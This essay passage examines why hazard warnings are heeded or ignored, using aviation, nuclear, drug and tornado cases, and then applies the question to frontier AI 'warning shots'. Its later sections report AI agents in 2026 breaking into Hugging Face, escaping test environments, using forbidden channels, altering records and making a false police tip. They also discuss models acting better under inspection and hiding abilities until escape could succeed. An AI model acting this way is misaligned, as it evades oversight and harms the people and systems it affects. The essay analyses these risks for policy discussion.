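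Most of the failed warnings reached someone with the power to act. The FAA had the NTSB's recommendations less than a month after the Windsor accident, and three months before the second MAX crash it had its own forecast of fifteen crashes. Controllers at Reagan National took their proposals to the part of the FAA that could move the helicopter route. Babcock & Wilcox could have rewritten its own instructions. Better communication would not have been enough in these cases. It might have saved TWA Flight 514, whose pilots never saw United's notice, and might have helped at OpenAI, where some of the signs apparently never reached the executives in charge of security.

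The people who decided to act early usually lost little by doing so. The FDA lost nothing by delaying another sleeping pill, because Merrell bore the loss. The biologists lost something by their own pause, but not much. Grounding a fleet or shutting a reactor costs far more, and the company that would pay can object, as the owner of Davis-Besse did. Three Mile Island does not fit this pattern, because new instructions would have cost little.

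In these cases, a good explanation of how a hazard worked did little to speed up acceptance, although officials and companies often want one before they respond. Nobody knew how thalidomide damaged nerves when Kelsey held up its approval. Investigators understood the DC-10's door failure within weeks, and the FAA described the MAX's fault fairly accurately in its emergency directive. Understanding the fault may even have slowed the response by suggesting quick fixes, such as a metal plate for the door and a checklist for the pilots, so that the aircraft could keep flying. When nobody knows the mechanism, the only options are to stop or carry on. This is a conjecture from a few cases, and it fits CFCs badly, because American agencies acted on a detailed chemical theory.

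### Why a harmless outcome is reassuring

A close call is evidence of two things. The accident can begin, which should worry people, and this time it ended well, which should reassure them a little. The danger of each flight is the product of two chances:

P(disaster) = P(the fault occurs) × P(disaster | the fault occurs)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers expect a cargo door to burst open once in a million flights and to destroy the aircraft 8 times out of 10. A door then bursts open after only 200,000 flights, and the crew land safely. The engineers might now expect the fault once in 200,000 flights and a crash 5 times out of 10:

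Before: 0.000001 × 0.8 = 0.0000008

After: 0.000005 × 0.5 = 0.0000025

The aircraft now looks three times as dangerous as before. Someone who considers only the safe landing will see that the second probability has fallen and conclude that the aircraft is safer than they feared.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people judge a near miss as if it were a success. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks to save time. His decisions were the same in all three versions of the story. In one, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck, and in the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the spacecraft survived by luck as when the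 mission went well, and much lower when it failed. Managers judged this way have little reason to investigate a flaw that their mission survived by luck.

In another experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover and could earn money for good results. They had to decide whether to drive on when bad weather might damage the wheels. All saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses had made the danger feel smaller without necessarily changing people's estimates of the odds. A game with small stakes is weak evidence of how engineers behave, but people who worked on real missions showed the same leniency in the first experiment.

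The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

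Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, worked with Dillon and Tinsley to look for the same pattern in the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They reported in 2016 that airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents and after near misses where the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. Most of the encounters at Reagan National were of this less obvious kind, since many were legal and most of the pilots probably thought nothing of them. According to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA’s tragedies*, a separate study of NASA that Madsen co-wrote found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed the importance of the project and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

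### The space shuttle's O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against the burning gas inside. NASA managers had known since 1977 that the seals had weaknesses, according to Vice. Hot gas first damaged a ring on the second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. On a later flight, the gas burned away a third of a ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only if it lost a whole radius, so managers said it had a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, objected that any burning showed something was wrong with the joint, so it could not be used to measure the remaining margin.

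Diane Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance" describes how the engineers came to accept the damage. In her account, they measured and explained each new kind of damage, judged it tolerable by the usual procedures, and then used it as the standard for judging the next flight. They followed the rules, and each step looked reasonable to them. They did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

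The flight record could not have settled the matter. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was still high:

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

Twenty-four safe flights were almost as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. Challenger broke apart on the 25th. Jones writes in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment afterwards because management had underestimated the danger. The NRC already used this kind of calculation to score its precursors.

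### Where investigators look

On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA to wait because of the cold. The two sides discussed the temperatures of earlier flights on which the seals had been damaged, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit (12 to 24 °C) and showed no pattern. The link between cold and damage became clear when the presidential commission later included the flights whose seals had come back intact. Gas had damaged the seals on all four flights with joints colder than 65 degrees, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights.

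People who study warnings tend to make the mistake of looking only at cases that ended in disaster. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that "multiple near misses preceded (and foreshadowed) every disaster and business crisis we studied", a passage that appears in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019). That may well be true, but a manager who has just had a near miss cannot tell from it how likely a disaster is without also knowing how many near misses led to nothing.

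Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials receive a thousand warnings, of which a hundred concern real hazards:

| | Hazard real | Hazard absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials accept the warning | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Officials set it aside | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Officials in this example accept 60 per cent of the warnings about real hazards. Investigators arrive only after the 40 disasters, and in each they find a warning that officials had set aside. They would have found the same thing if officials had accepted 90 of the hundred warnings, or none. The proportion of accepted warnings therefore cannot be calculated from disasters, however many one studies. The 810 warnings that officials were right to set aside leave almost no record. The 60 hazards that officials prevented also leave little trace, and critics may later call some of them false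 alarms because nothing happened. The warning about thalidomide avoided that label only because the drug had been sold in other countries, where it caused harm.

Collections of case studies such as the *Late lessons* volumes have this problem too. So do the cases in the table, because each left a long public record, and most did so because somebody died or a reactor was wrecked. Some kinds of failure also attract more investigation than others. The management writer Robert Mittelstaedt told Knowledge at Wharton that an air crash or a nuclear accident sets off a formal inquiry at once, while companies rarely examine their own business mistakes rigorously unless somebody has broken the law. Aviation and nuclear power may seem to ignore many warnings partly because investigators look for ignored warnings in those industries.

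Hindsight also affects which signal counts as the first. Boeing's simulator result appears in the table because investigators went back through the company's records after two crashes. In 2012 it was one observation among many from the test programme, and judging it fairly would require knowing how many of the others looked equally alarming but turned out to be harmless. The FDA's reviewers, for example, also worried about how patients absorbed thalidomide, a concern few people remember because the harm took a different form.

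None of this excuses the people who set the warnings aside. The NTSB had warned the FAA in writing that a DC-10's floor could collapse, so the FAA did not need hindsight to know of the danger.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Needless precautions should be easier to find than ignored warnings, because somebody had to pay for them. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

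They accepted a case as genuine only if it passed two tests. A regulator must have imposed some measure because of the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. For the evidence they relied on international expert panels where these existed, then on national bodies, and on individual journal articles only as a last resort. Their full list of cases gives the following totals:

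| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

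The other three genuine false alarms were the American swine flu programme of 1976, the long American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms "is misplaced".

Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but this figure does not measure how often precautions prove unnecessary, because the 88 are accusations, some of them poor. A 1994 book, for example, called the destruction of the ozone layer a false alarm years after the Antarctic hole had appeared. The low percentage is therefore evidence against the critics who compiled the list. To estimate how often regulators overreact, a researcher would have to start from the precautions that regulators took, including those that nobody complained about. The list also omits the recombinant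 DNA guidelines, although they restricted experiments for years and the feared hazard never appeared.

Unsettled cases are the largest group, and they could greatly change the share of false alarms. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real or false, 4 were false, or one in eight. If regulators had acted on all 32 unsettled risks and every one had turned out to be false, the share would be 36 out of 64, more than half. It is also hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A test that requires high confidence of no harm will therefore leave many false alarms in the unsettled group.

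The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the most direct criticism in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a response to the first version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that it classed many uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, the researchers had treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measured facts. In one, they had taken an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin was real. Cox argued that by such standards even a nonexistent risk could pass as real.

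The categories also look loose in the other direction. Hansen and Tickner list mad cow disease as unsettled, though people had died of the human form. They concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and say they set out their criteria so that others could repeat the work. Their claim that published lists of regulatory overreaction are unreliable is well supported. The evidence does not support their broader claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, because they did not count the two in a comparable way.

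The European Environment Agency gives a different reason to tolerate false alarms. Officials can cancel an unnecessary precaution at the loss of only some time and money, while a missed hazard may do damage that nobody can undo. That argument suits the pause on recombinant DNA and the ban on CFC sprays, but some precautions also do permanent harm. In 1976 a new flu virus resembling the virus of 1918 infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. No epidemic followed, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time reports of a rare paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome, stopped the programme. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths, and the illness was several times more common among the vaccinated.

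Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew at the time, since a new strain had always led to a major epidemic before. One expert had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal. The director of the agency in charge thought distribution would then take too long. This was a serious concern, because in 1957 the outbreak had arrived when only about a quarter of the doses had been given out. Storing the vaccine would still have let officials prepare without yet exposing anyone to its side effects.

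### What a fair sample would need

To find out how often people accept sound warnings, a researcher would have to list all warnings, including trivial ones, as they arrived, before anybody knew how they would turn out. The researcher would need to decide in advance what counts as acceptance and how many years to wait, and then have experts judge each hazard without knowing what officials had done about it. Accepted warnings would still be hard to assess, because a successful precaution prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary. The researcher would need to compare these cases with places where nobody acted, such as Britain and West Germany for thalidomide.

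Researchers could draw a few hundred warnings at random from an existing list, such as the reports that plant owners file with the NRC or NASA's aviation alerts, and trace what happened to each. The results would hold only for well-organised industries that already collect reports, and would probably overstate how often other industries accept warnings in time.

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample than Hansen and Tickner did. He took 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971 from another researcher's 1977 book, and judged a generation later whether the warnings had been valid. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, reports that 18 were valid and 13, or about 42 per cent, were false, against less than 5 per cent in Hansen and Tickner's count. The two counts measure different things, because Mazur included warnings on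 which no regulator had acted. They also disagree about individual cases, such as the cranberry scare of 1959, when Americans feared that a weedkiller on the fruit caused cancer. The review calls it a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner class it as unsettled.

Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than warnings from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference. By that rule Molina and Rowland's paper deserved attention, but so did the saccharin studies. His sample includes only warnings that became public controversies, so it leaves out cases like Bert Dunn's memo, which stayed inside Babcock & Wilcox until the accident.

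Tornado warnings are much easier to check than warnings about new technology, because the warning doesn't affect whether a tornado forms and the outcome is known within hours. *False alarms and close calls* reports that no tornado followed 76 per cent of American tornado warnings in 2003. It criticises the official score for counting each warning as either a hit or a miss, with no credit for close calls. Even with complete records, the false-alarm rate therefore depends on how a false alarm is defined.

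Such complete records also make it possible to measure the harm done by false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas with different shares of false warnings. Where the share was higher by one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas), tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people, other things being equal, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter. Fewer false alarms saved about as many people as longer notice did, and the study concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes. Hansen and Tickner's accounting includes money, side effects and diverted resources, but not this loss of trust in later warnings.

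## Whether warnings about frontier AI will be accepted in time

People who worry about advanced AI were arguing about warnings long before agents broke into Hugging Face. Many of them use "warning shot" to mean a small disaster or near-disaster that might persuade governments and companies to act. Some think no such event will be clear enough to overcome doubt and commercial pressure. Others expect visible failures to change minds, provided someone has a response ready. Until the second half of 2026, both sides had to rely mostly on examples from other technologies.

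### Smoke without a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known sceptical argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley left groups of three students in a room that filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes this to everyone trying to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone know that the others also know there may be a fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

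Yudkowsky expects AI to produce warning signs but never a clear alarm, because each sign is "always going to be arguable". When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Experts may not give reliable warning either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. In 1939, three years before he produced a chain reaction in uranium, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that it was impossible.

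Yudkowsky was writing about how anyone would know that human-level AI was near. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, applies the argument to accidents in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*. He calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one person sees a narrow escape where another sees a bug the company has already patched. Early failures will also tend to look clumsy. Sydney's threats were funny because the chatbot could not carry them out, and when later models behaved the same way, people were used to it.

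People can decide in advance how to interpret a near miss, as the NRC does when it scores a stuck valve. This matters because, in experiments by Tinsley and her colleagues, how people interpreted a near miss affected how much risk they took afterwards. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay said that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. Another suggested asking AI researchers to name beforehand the achievement that would alarm them. AI developers could do something similar with incidents, but they would first have to agree on which ones count as warnings.

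### What COVID-19 says about governments

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that even a clear warning would achieve little. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly. Few people do the riskiest experiments, governments often pay for them, and no large industry depends on them. Yet a pandemic that killed millions did not lead to a global ban. Soares concluded that if governments could not manage this, they would not manage AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the danger is more abstract.

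COVID-19 is a poor test of how governments respond to a clear warning, because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. Smaller events with a known cause had more effect on policy. In 2011, American policy on risky pathogen research covered only influenza, as Evans and Muldoon (2021) describe in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the government widened it after a series of laboratory safety scares in 2014. It also stopped funding some of the experiments for three years. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the United States again seemed inclined to end public funding, though they saw little or no global coordination. Washington could act alone because it was paying for the work, as the NIH was with recombinant DNA, but it can't use funding to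 restrain AI companies that raise their own money.

Critics of Soares's post listed cases in which governments did respond to a threat, sometimes before any disaster. Engineers repaired old software before its two-digit dates could fail in 2000, the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991, and astronomers track asteroids that might hit the Earth. One reader who had worked on British policy during the pandemic said it had been easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has. This reply shifts the question from whether governments will act to whether they will do enough. Soares may be right that they will not do enough, but that is a much weaker claim than that they will do almost nothing.

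### What a warning needs in order to work

Researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have listed the conditions a useful warning would have to meet. The table applies them to the Hugging Face break-in.

| Condition | Meaning | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to happen | It happened |
| Timely | It leaves time to respond | Probably, though nobody knows how much |
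| Visceral | People feel it, rather than just understand it | Partly, as it resembled science fiction but hurt nobody |
| Sudden | It happens quickly, so people do not get used to it | Yes, it took three days |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought possible | For most politicians, though OpenAI had seen signs since May |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Yes, because OpenAI said so |
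| Provokes a backlash | It turns people against further development, not towards it | Partly |
| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy and can promote it | Hardly, as existing laws did not cover it well |

The same researchers applied these conditions to several imagined disasters and found it quite plausible that no warning would lead to an adequate response. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for instance, investigators might never discover that AI was involved, and governments would probably want more AI to develop vaccines. But by "adequate" the researchers mean strong enough to prevent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A law requiring developers to report near misses would not meet that standard, although it would be a real improvement.

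Attribution has already failed once, in May 2026, when somebody flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of harmful packages and the site had to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), and OpenAI said it was investigating. The attack came two months before the Hugging Face break-in, but it could not serve as a warning about AI while nobody knew that AI was involved.

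Comparisons of past crises suggest that the conditions for an international treaty are stricter still. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed two treaties within five months, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping each other respond. Fallout had crossed borders, everyone could identify its source, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War accepted. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and led to American reforms but no treaty. The ozone agreement was helped by substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals and by a United Nations negotiating process. These few famous cases differ in many ways, so they cannot show that all the conditions are necessary.

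Having a proposal ready seems to matter within a country too. Senator Kefauver's long campaign for stricter drug laws succeeded less than three months after Frances Kelsey's story reached the front page. A ready plan makes a response faster, but not necessarily appropriate. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the example of American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a reason to do so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

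Those who want to prepare for AI warnings argue that early failures are more likely than older theories assumed. Developers replace their models often, and a model's successor might not share its goals, so a model might act on its goals before it was strong enough to succeed. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, and one could overestimate its abilities. The proposed preparations include drafting laws and commitments before a crisis, when fewer people are panicking or defending an investment.

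Some campaigners for a pause in AI development dislike this approach. They think it is callous to hope for a disaster and a mistake to rely on one, because people who have not already thought about the danger will blame something else or get used to it. Obstetricians who each saw one baby harmed by thalidomide had similar difficulty identifying the cause. The campaigners would rather persuade the public now with existing evidence. The two groups recommend much of the same work, but they disagree about whether to press the strongest proposals today or save some until politicians are listening.

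### Which predictions held up in 2026

The sceptics were right about the months before July. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, lists warnings from that period that had little effect. In April, Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but it did so deep in a 244-page document. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. A person directed that attack, so it is a warning about misuse more than about uncontrolled agents. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face break-in got attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the developer stressed that it mattered. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and the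 world.

The response was stronger than the sceptics had led people to expect. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Developers paused some of their most valuable work. By November Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX had called for a coordinated slowdown, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), a bdnews24 report. In 2022 a reader of Soares's post mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7 per cent chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That figure now looks too low, although such markets can be small and these calls for a slowdown came from chief executives rather than researchers.

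The government response fits the sceptics' view better. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington in late July to press for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model. He declined to testify at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley. Senators there disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley wanted new regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The day after the hearing, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced a bill to make companies civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack something. The bill had not become law by 9 November.

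The alarm also led to some demand for more AI. On 18 November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House for security standards for AI agents and for faster development of AI tools for defence. The two requests are compatible, and good defences would help. But a company can meet the second request by building a more capable model, which is what people who want a halt had feared.

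Gwern was right that people would interpret the same event differently. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a split over whether OpenAI's announcement was marketing or an admission, and the security company Recorded Future, in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, was more concerned about poor monitoring than about the agents' abilities. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic paused work while experts were still arguing about the cause. A company can stop its own training run without common knowledge, but to join a general slowdown it needs something closer to common knowledge, because it has to believe that its rivals will stop too. This may be why the pauses came within weeks while the coordinated slowdown remained a proposal.

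In 2022 another reader of Soares's post imagined a similar outcome, in which a warning led the companies to slow down without any change in policy. Soares placed more hope in companies than in governments, according to the colleague who defended him. But voluntary pauses depend on companies that lose money by pausing, and both developers resumed most of the work they had paused in the summer.

Four months is too short a time to conclude that governments have failed. Congress passed its aircraft certification law 26 months after the first MAX crash, and the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after British scientists reported the ozone hole. But if governments take that long to act on AI, developers may replace their models several times in the meantime.

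### Where the comparison with older technologies fails

AI developers keep changing their products, so a warning about one version may not apply to the next, whereas the 737 MAX fleet shared one design and a lesson from one crash applied to every aircraft. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four popular chatbots had given its testers information useful for planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI replied that the tests had used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since made considerable safety improvements, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Such a reply may be true each time, but it lets a company set aside any warning that takes a few months to verify.

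Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody can trace a model's fault to its source. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA identified the probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. AI does differ from spacecraft in this respect, but it differs much less from drugs. Kelsey did not know how thalidomide damaged nerves, and regulators still approve drugs based on trial results without fully understanding how the drugs work. AI investigators also have one advantage over plane crash investigators, because they can restart a model from the middle of an incident and change the evidence it sees. Anthropic did this, but the restarts did not reveal a single root cause.

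Unlike a cargo door, an AI model might behave better when it is being inspected. Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip is weak evidence of this, because it had little in common with the blackmail test that the model had passed. Regulators have faced deliberate cheating before, when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use, which is harder when the model writes the reasoning that the monitor reads. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test. In July's cases, Anthropic's models caused real damage while describing the internet as a simulation.

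A developer can offer a new model to millions of people within days, while Boeing needed nearly two years to deliver 387 MAX aircraft. The median AI incident on Manifold Security's list took 70 days to become public, so a faulty model could be in wide use before outsiders heard of the first warning. A developer can also withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, whereas CFCs stay in the air for decades. But if the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.

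In most countries, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval. Officials there have no more power to block a release than British officials had when thalidomide first went on sale. Courts are an uncertain substitute. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may not provide a clear answer.

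Early action on AI is possible without an approval system, since American agencies restricted CFC sprays without one. Congress could also create such a system, as it did for drug safety in 1938. But most of the known AI break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so a rule covering only releases would not have applied to them. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA are a better model in this respect, because they covered experiments.

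The most serious objection is that the worst outcome may have no smaller versions to serve as warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They also expect a superintelligence to win its first open conflict with people, so any disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker system, and governments might draw the wrong lesson from it.

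A simple calculation shows when this objection has force. Suppose that models repeatedly try to escape human control, that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that people notice a failed attempt with probability *q*. The chance that they notice a failure before an attempt succeeds is:

P(warning) = (1 − p)q / [p + (1 − p)q]

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Warning, if people notice half of failures | Warning, if people notice 90 per cent |
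|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 82 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |

The numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent. But a warning is likely if weak models make clumsy attempts. If a capable model waits until it is nearly certain to succeed, there will probably be no warning, and better monitoring of failed attempts barely helps.

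A precursor can, however, be a step towards a disaster rather than a small version of it. The NRC scores a stuck valve because it is one step towards a meltdown. Leaving a test environment, communicating through forbidden channels and altering records could all be steps towards a loss of control, and OpenAI's agents took all three in July. Nobody has a model of how such steps combine in AI, as the NRC does for reactors, and even the NRC's programme missed the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. If an AI system hides its abilities until it can succeed, the only warning may be a theoretical one like Molina and Rowland's in 1974. American officials acted on that prediction, but the spray cans they banned were easy to do without.
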